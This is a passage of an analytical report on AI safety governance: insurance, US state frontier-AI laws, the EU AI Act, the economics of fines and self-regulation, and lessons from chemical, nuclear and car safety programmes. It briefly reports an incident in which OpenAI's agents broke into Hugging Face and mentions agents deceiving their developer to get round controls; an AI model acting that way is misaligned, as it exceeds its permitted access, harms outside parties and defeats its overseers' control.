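Insurers hesitate partly because they have little history of AI claims on which to base prices. They also fear many claims at once, which they rarely face with risks such as fire. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could hit them all on the same day.

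Insurance exclusions for AI don't necessarily weaken a company's incentive to be careful. If a travel agency's policy no longer covers its chatbot, the agency pays for the chatbot's mistakes, so it has more reason to test the product and demand a safer model from its supplier than if an insurer covered every mistake at a flat price. But the agency may go bankrupt after a large claim, and then the customer bears the loss. Without cover for AI, there is also no insurer to compare the agency's safeguards with those of other firms and charge it more if they are worse.

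## Regulation: whether voluntary practice becomes law or takes its place

Legislators can require a safeguard before anyone is hurt, whereas courts and insurers put a price on harm after it happens. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the largest AI developers, and all three build on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing.

### From company policy to statute

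When Karnofsky and METR promoted the idea of frameworks in 2023, he hoped that voluntary practice would inform regulation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes the frameworks partly as a testbed for regulation. If politicians came to care a great deal about AI risk, they could treat the companies' practices as a minimum and demand more, but if they cared little, those practices might be the best anyone would get.

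Wildeford recounts that airlines also adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and that the US aviation regulator later built its rules on them. He thinks a trial period matters because untested rules can backfire. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects.

California first tried to go well beyond what companies were doing. SB 1047 would have put duties on AI developers, firms that rent out computing power, and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington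 think tank, found the same pattern among state bills on frontier AI, with the strictest failing and modest ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law.

Legislators in California and New York acknowledge that their rules build on developers' voluntary practice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) finds that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, repeats the finding almost word for word.

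SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how they define dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators and protect model weights. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

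When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that these requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The law mainly adds deadlines, fines, protection for employees who report dangers, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois adopted most of this and changed some of the details.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code |
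|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
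| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which means every major frontier developer in the world. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In principle, the states have created a common rule, although a developer with no staff or assets in the United States may be hard to fine.

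Illinois made its rules stricter than California's and New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly outside audit, which legislators in both of the other states had proposed and then removed. But comparison between states also lowered standards. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which brought them closer to California's. California had also started at $10 million, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law, with its smaller fine, a blueprint for other states.

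Amendments to California's bill, SB 53, also made the assessments of internal models confidential and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The narrower definition might leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents injured nobody, and nobody has reported anything like $1 billion of damage. SB 53 would therefore require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

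The European Union reached a similar result by passing the law first. Its AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in 2025 explains how. Signing the code is voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that signatories, including OpenAI, can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign but must still comply by other means.

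The code asks for a framework much like the ones companies had written for themselves. But CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The reporting duties have a weaker legal basis. LawAI points out that the act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and fits the underlying models badly. The Commission has issued guidelines to address this, but they aren't binding.

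### What the fines add to the decision

Gallagher reported early in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, the $3 million maximum penalty for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois equals 79 minutes of revenue. The maximum EU fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

In the inequality, a fine adds to *L*, the legal cost that a safeguard avoids. Suppose a developer's framework promises weapons classifiers for a product with a computing bill of $10 million a month, and the developer switches them off. Each month there is a 10% chance that the attorney general finds out and wins the full $1 million, so the expected fine is $100,000 a month. That equals the cost of running Anthropic's newer classifiers, which is 1% of the computing bill, but it is only 4% of the $2.37 million that the older version would have cost. The fine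 makes no practical difference to the decision on a pause that costs $400 million a month, as in the earlier example.

The calculation depends on how courts count violations. The state laws set a maximum fine "per violation" but don't specify whether a safeguard that stays off for a month counts as one violation or thirty. If each day counted and the attorney general always found out, the monthly fine would rise to $30 million, many times the cost of the older classifiers.

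Audits make a small fine more effective because they make violations more likely to be discovered. If the yearly audit in Illinois raised the chance that the attorney general learns of a breach from 10% to 80%, the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $800,000. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer and may not accept payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

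But the developer still chooses its auditor each year and may forbid it to take away notes or copies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects developers to have few qualified auditors to choose from at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

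The laws probably affect incentives mostly through provisions other than the fines. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This raises *W*, the loss from a visible withdrawal, because the company can no longer weaken its policy gradually and hope that nobody compares the versions. Staff who work on serious risks can go to the authorities without losing their jobs. Ordinary people can't sue under the New York and Illinois acts, but all three laws leave existing legal rights intact, so a victim's lawyer could cite a developer's breach of its own framework as evidence of carelessness.

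### Laws that let companies write the rules

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, and New York's amended RAISE Act requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. Neither law sets a standard for how safe a model must be. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that rule.

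A law of this kind punishes a company for breaking a strict policy but not for writing a weak one, so the company's lawyers have a reason to make the policy easy to follow.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best test so far of whether voluntary practice becomes law or takes its place. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, this leaves Anthropic's detailed commitments without legal force.

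Anthropic had given its reasons in December 2025, before this criticism appeared. It said the compliance framework explains its approach to reducing risks, and much of the framework had evolved from its existing practices. It also said the voluntary policy would continue to describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. These reasons don't answer Gallagher's point about binding safeguards.

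Even if Anthropic had used its voluntary policy, rather than a separate document, to comply with SB 53, it could still have dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It would have had to publish the change and a justification, and it did publish both. Anthropic had written, accurately, that the law would ensure companies couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly", but the law still lets them do so openly.

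The separation between the compliance framework and the voluntary policy matters more for safeguards already in use. If Anthropic promised in the compliance framework to use its weapons classifiers and then switched them off, California could fine it. If the promise appears only in the voluntary policy, switching them off might not break any law. Anthropic would still have to be honest about it, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

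There is a reasonable defence of having two documents. If every sentence of the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones, and the public would lose a statement of what the company thinks safety requires. Karnofsky also reports that the policy worked inside Anthropic mainly because everybody knew its goals were public and had leadership's support, and neither condition depends on a legal penalty. But accepting this defence means accepting that the law, as written, doesn't enforce the commitments people cared about.

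The law faced a second test within weeks of taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its Preparedness Framework required. If OpenAI relies on that framework to comply with SB 53, failing to follow it would be a violation. But only the attorney general can sue, and he would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread a sentence it wrote itself and calls ambiguous. A company has a considerable advantage in such a dispute when it writes both the rule and the first official interpretation of it. Even if the attorney general won, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

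The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, defends this flexibility because he thinks AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details but doesn't want the companies to write them either. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose an alternative in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies, none of which exist yet, to develop the technical methods and check companies against them.

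Karnofsky thinks the deeper limit is political. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, so it is much easier to require practices that developers already follow. He sees no law close to passing that would require specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He hopes companies will adopt more and more measures that reduce risk without slowing them, and that law will gradually make those measures compulsory. Cheap classifiers are an obvious candidate, but slower development isn't, because no company will adopt it first.

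### A law about one kind of product

California took a different approach to chatbots that people use as friends or partners. SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for how these products behave. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

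Unlike the frontier laws, SB 243 lets people sue if they are injured because an operator broke the law. They can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is more, plus lawyers' fees, which makes small claims worthwhile for lawyers to take. If 10,000 injured teenagers each proved one violation, the operator would owe them at least $10 million, ten times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Because the operator owes more as it harms more people, its incentive to comply grows with the number of people who use the product.

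The break reminder also shows why it matters that the law sets the content. Hardly any teenagers on Instagram had turned on Meta's optional prompt. SB 243 makes the reminder the default for known minors at every covered company, so a rival can't win users by leaving it out.

But the duties toward minors apply only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, so operators have some reason not to find out users' ages. The law also doesn't restrict the features that keep people talking. An earlier version of the bill would have made operators prevent chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourages compulsive use, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law doesn't make flattering chatbots less profitable. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably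 harm them.

### How a voluntary measure can prevent a law

So far, voluntary practice has led to legislation, though weak legislation. It may also have prevented stronger laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how this happens. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise a campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, the campaign and the companies compete for political influence, and the result is a binding rule.

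Suppose, with invented figures, that a $40 million campaign would win a law worth $100 million to the public, a net gain of $60 million. If companies voluntarily offer a measure worth $60 million, the public is as well off as it would have been after the campaign, which would now bring no further net gain, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett show that under certain conditions self-regulation of this kind leaves everybody at least as well off, once the cost of political influence is counted.

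The economists also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases in US states, using membership in conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was. Companies reduced their releases more in states where more people belonged to these groups. So a voluntary measure can be a real improvement even when companies adopt it because of the threat of a law, which the measure then helps to avert.

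Two assumptions make this result less reassuring for AI. One is that the voluntary measure lasts. A factory that has installed new equipment will probably keep using it, but a company can quickly rewrite a policy. Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford notes that it withdrew the promise in 2025. If campaigners disband because of a promise like that, they have to organise all over again when the company breaks it.

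The other is the cost of campaigning. If organising cost $80 million instead of $40 million, companies could prevent the campaign with a measure worth only $20 million. The model therefore predicts that anything that makes legislation harder to win will also weaken voluntary measures. A federal law that overrode the states' AI laws would make legislation harder to win, because campaigners who can now try California, New York or Illinois would have only Congress.

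### The dispute over federal law

In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December the Trump administration issued an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. According to Gallagher, the recommendations would override state AI laws but included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards.

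The administration came closer to regulation in the spring. Anthropic had restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without help. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were "studying possibly an executive order" that would require developers to prove such models safe before releasing them. But the order Trump signed in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models. By then a federal testing centre had agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

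This sequence fits the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, because officials considered a compulsory check and the industry's willingness to cooperate made a voluntary one look sufficient. But it is weak evidence for the model, because the administration had opposed AI regulation since taking office and might have chosen the voluntary version anyway. The White House Accord in September, when companies made promises and Trump argued that they should police themselves, is weak evidence for the same reason. If self-policing has forestalled federal rules, it probably did so by making it easier for the administration to defend a decision it already favoured.

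The companies disagree about what a federal law should contain. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal that would replace state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered the override of state law in far more detail than the methods of measuring risk, the thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress enacted the override first, companies would be free of the state laws before most of the replacement had been built.

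Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. The company proposes government-backed testing modelled on aviation, and says Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the measures in the plan. It wants the override to cover only the functions that the federal system takes over, and to leave people's right to sue under state law intact. Three months earlier, GovAI had argued that if Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals weren't bound by it, the company ought to campaign harder for rules that would bind them. The plan partly meets that criticism.

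Some state laws already let developers follow federal rules instead. California and New York allow this for incident reporting, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois accepts a federal system in place of its whole act, but only if that system also requires independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly also considered a bill that would have accepted a developer's agreement to follow the EU's requirements. Clauses like these address the industry's complaint about having to satisfy many different regulators, while keeping the standard in place. If a company supports overriding state law but objects to such a clause, the number of regulators is probably not its main concern.

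As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the state laws remain the main binding rules on catastrophic risk in the United States. The AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to chatbots, is still a bill. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

### Do small remedies weaken support for larger ones?

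Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett assume that the public weighs a voluntary measure correctly. People may instead overestimate it and so lose interest in a stronger remedy. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly with climate policy.

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when a nudge was also available that would enroll households in green energy by default but let them opt out. The tax would reduce emissions far more, but it visibly costs people money. The researchers think the nudge offered false hope that the problem could be solved without much sacrifice.

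When the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and people liked the nudge as much as before. This suggests that small measures undermine support for large ones when their effects are exaggerated, and that governments can use both.

Nick Chater and Loewenstein draw a broader conclusion in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). An "i-frame" policy tries to help individuals behave better within the existing system, and an "s-frame" policy changes the system's rules, taxes or incentives. Both men had worked on i-frame policies for years and came to think that this work had led their field astray. Part of their complaint is that the effects are small. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos had compared nudges in academic journals with trials run by two large US nudge units. Nudges raised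 the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the units' own trials.

Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies opposed to regulation have deliberately promoted the individual view. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which directs attention to drivers and households instead of oil producers. In replies published with the article, several researchers objected that individual and systemic measures can support each other.

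Other experiments give mixed results. Seth Werfel found that people in Japan who had just listed the ways they saved energy at home became less supportive of a government tax on carbon emissions (*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, 2017). Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that drawing attention to people's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Voluntary action seems to reduce support for regulation in some conditions, particularly when people believe that enough is already happening, but not in general.

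No published study seems to have tested this for AI. The climate results apply best to measures that rely on users to act, such as parental controls, break reminders and the personality menu in ChatGPT. They apply less well to weapons classifiers or outside audits, which change what the company does and require nothing of the public. Legislators may also react differently from survey participants, because lobbyists and experts tell them what a measure leaves out.

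The state laws provide some indirect evidence. The leading developers had frameworks by the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which might have made a strict law seem unnecessary. But CSIS attributes the loss of the strictest provisions largely to opposition from the people they would have affected, and describes the resistance to compulsory outside evaluation in New York as fierce. Legislators who were satisfied with the frameworks wouldn't have proposed these provisions. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling a random half of a group of state legislators about the companies' frameworks and asking the whole group whether developers should need a licence.

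## Voluntary safety programmes in chemicals, nuclear power and cars

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, which is too short a time to show whether voluntary safety measures last. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and carmakers have decades of experience with safety programmes that went beyond legal requirements, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these programmes.

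### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Few Americans distinguished one chemical company from another, so the disaster hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and by the end of the decade the main US trade association had made it a condition of membership.

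According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the six codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergencies, waste and workers' health. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

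Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone for this, partly because competition law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

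King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic chemical releases that US plants have to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below the estimated normal amount for its size and branch of the industry, so that a plant couldn't look clean just because it was small or made harmless products.

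The sample included 130 firms that belonged to the programme in 1990, and they owned about a third of the plants. They were larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more for their size and line of business. Members then improved no faster than non-members. One of the two statistical methods found that they improved more slowly. The other found no significant difference, but it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the decade, and the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

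These results may make the members look a little dirtier than they were, if they reported their releases more carefully than other firms did. Even so, the data contain no evidence that the programme made its members cleaner.

King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme for protection. Membership made a polluting company look like a clean one, and after an accident its lawyers could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Among AI companies, by contrast, the first to sign the 2023 White House commitments scored higher on fulfilling them than those that signed later.

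The programme may have done more about accidents than about pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for the kind of firm that joins and still found that membership made pollution worse. But their companion study of 2,963 plants, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that members had fewer accidents. One explanation is that members worked hardest on the harms that already cost them money. An explosion injures a company's own staff, stops production and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals does none of these things.

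### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outsiders would have to certify its members. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, one reason was that membership no longer distinguished a company from competitors that only obeyed the law, which covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. From 2005, accredited auditors visited members' headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

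In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after certification began, using data from 1996 to 2010 and non-members as a control group. On average, certification had no detectable effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

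The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a company could have an excellent system with modest goals. However, Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. ISO 14001 also concerns management systems, but owners choose whether to certify each plant, so the certificate may attract plants that were going to improve anyway.

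### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could close them all. The federal Price-Anderson Act also ties the operators together financially, since all reactor owners have to contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance on the plant where it happened. Devanney, a blogger who writes about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact".

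An invented example shows why operators would pay to have their competitors inspected. Suppose a badly run plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost every other operator $500 million in compensation, shutdowns and stricter rules. Each of them would lose an expected $5 million a year. There were 26 operators in 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. With that many, the other 25 would together lose an expected $125 million a year, which is more than INPO's whole budget of about $110 million.

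INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, and a full review takes 18 to 25 experts, many of them on loan from other plants. They watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant's performance with standards that are often stricter than the law, and give the plant an overall rating from 1 to 5. Between visits, INPO staff monitor the plant's data for early signs of decline.

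The inspectors report to the utility's chief executive in person. Chief executives must also attend a meeting about the ratings, where those with poorly rated plants have to answer for them, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who then ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

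INPO can go to a utility's board if the chief executive doesn't respond, and it can suspend the company's membership. Its reports also go to the operators' joint insurer, and poor results affect what a member pays. Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If inspectors find that a plant is breaking federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice sent its own assessment to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

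These arrangements depend on secrecy. Members may not use the reports against competitors, and staff speak frankly because they expect their words to stay within the industry. As a result, the public can't compare plants by their INPO ratings. The regulator partly makes up for this, since it inspects the plants itself and can observe some of INPO's visits.

The United States hasn't had another nuclear accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, and the typical plant now produces more than 93% of its maximum output. But INPO wrote most of the praise in the NRC report, and because every operator joined, researchers have no non-members to compare with the members. The NRC's own regulation may also deserve part of the credit. Safety has been good for business too. According to an INPO executive interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), recovering from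 even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, preventing 11 shutdowns a year would cover INPO's budget.

New companies may not see it that way. Of nine start-ups in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Camacho found that only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some told him that they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit to a system that INPO had designed for much larger reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, so the success of a voluntary programme is being used to justify weakening the regulator that backs it.

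### Why the oil industry did not copy INPO

Oil companies had a shared reputation too, and their largest trade body, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote safety standards for them. The institute also lobbied, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in 2011 that the institute had resisted compulsory safety management systems for offshore drilling. The US government required these systems only after the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, almost two decades after Britain did.

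INPO stays out of politics because lobbying for nuclear power would make its inspections less credible. The chemical industry's association, like the oil industry's, both lobbied for its members and oversaw their safety, and it was originally set up to protect them from regulation. An organisation that has to make its industry look safe has a conflict of interest when it finds an unsafe member.

The commission also thought that airlines and nuclear operators had a stronger motive than oil companies, because neither passengers nor governments would tolerate frequent accidents. Drivers still needed petrol after Deepwater Horizon. The commission recommended that the oil industry police itself to supplement government oversight, but warned that self-policing could not replace that oversight.

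### Safety that carmakers could sell

Chemical companies and nuclear operators can rarely charge more for being safe, but carmakers can try. Ford tried with its 1956 models, which had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would do less damage to the driver's chest. It sold seat belts and padded dashboards as extras, and Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, made safety a theme of the advertising. Chevrolet sold more cars that year, and people in the industry joked about McNamara's focus on safety.

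Carmakers long cited Ford's 1956 safety campaign as proof that safety doesn't sell. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford sales manager in Philadelphia, remembered the campaign as a failure and credited a cheap instalment plan with rescuing sales in his district. Ralph Nader disputed this account in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), arguing that buyers had liked the safety features and that Ford toned down the campaign under pressure from General Motors, Chevrolet's owner, which didn't want car buyers thinking about crashes. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, but it had done so by a wider margin the year before, so the campaign may not have hurt Ford's sales. Nobody can settle the question from the sales totals, because Ford and Chevrolet differed in styling, engines and price as well as in safety.

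Ford's customers also had only Ford's word that its cars were safer. Since 1979, a federal agency has crashed new cars into barriers and published the results. According to *Vehicle Safety*, a 2005 review by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency picks models that it expects to sell well or that have important design changes, and rates them from one to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which doesn't sell cars, runs separate tests. Car insurers fund the institute, and they save money when fewer people get hurt.

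In May 2013 the IIHS published results for small sport utility vehicles in a new and difficult test, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits the barrier. The Subaru Forester won the IIHS's top award and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest rating. Cicchino (2013) then surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships for *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*. Dealers reported that Forester sales had risen 14% and Patriot sales had fallen 2%, according to the IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*.

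The evidence is weaker than the IIHS president's conclusion that "safety sells" suggests. It comes from dealers' reports, the IIHS was judging the effect of its own ratings, and Subaru had just introduced a redesigned Forester. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) is a more careful test that uses the underlying crash measurements to separate the effect of a rating from the other reasons people buy a car. It also finds that buyers respond to ratings.

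Carmakers also responded when the IIHS started its frontal crash test in 1995. They redesigned more models than usual that year, and models designed afterwards did steadily better in the test. No law required these changes. The companies expected buyers to look at the scores, and a good score was worth having whether or not crashes were in the news, so the test changed their incentives.

Ratings also have side effects. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* points out that manufacturers have a reason to design cars for the government's 35-mile-an-hour test, although about 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds. A car designed for the test may protect people less well at those speeds. Some of the safety gain may also be lost if drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, as Peltzman argued.

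A heavier car protects its occupants better in a collision but does more harm to the people it hits. Ratings currently leave out differences in weight between cars. Duong and Scott estimate that if ratings included weight, manufacturers would make cars heavier. For every 100 pounds added to a typical vehicle, a company would add about 7 pounds to its own in response. Giving buyers more accurate information about their own risk would therefore increase the harm to people outside the car.

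### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns whole industries. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied individual US factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these factories had promised to look for their own violations and report them, and Short and Toffel examined which ones followed through.

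Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law, where regulators most needed self-policing, were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

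In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports Short's view that activists can serve as "another set of eyeballs". On this evidence, the White House Accord looks fragile, because its signatories made their promises while governments were threatening to act, especially against OpenAI, which was under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in. But evaluators with desks inside Anthropic and OpenAI might help more than the small fines in state law would suggest, because being watched seems to matter so much.

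### Four conditions, and whether AI developers meet them

These programmes suggest four conditions under which voluntary safety lasts: outside checks on results, a reputation that companies share, a regulator that can act when self-policing fails, and buyers who can see quality. None of the three industries met all four. INPO's programme has lasted even though buyers can't see its ratings, and crash-test ratings changed car design without carmakers sharing a reputation.

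AI developers are beginning to have outside checks under the Accord and the Illinois law, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord's signatories will write their own minimum standards. This is closer to Responsible Care's certificates than to INPO, where one organisation rates every plant on the same scale. Outside checks are also harder in AI than in nuclear power. INPO's inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, but nobody has decades of experience with AI agents that can break into other companies' computers. Reviewers on loan from a rival laboratory would also see trade secrets worth far more than anything a utility could learn from its neighbour.

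AI developers only partly share a reputation. A catastrophe could lead governments to shut the whole industry down, but a smaller scandal can help competitors. When OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal in February 2026, many of its customers moved to Claude. After an accident at another company's plant, a nuclear utility usually can't win that company's customers, and it may have to help pay for the damage. Legislators could give AI developers a similar financial reason to inspect each other by making all of them contribute when one causes a disaster it can't pay for, although the careful developers would object to insuring the careless ones.

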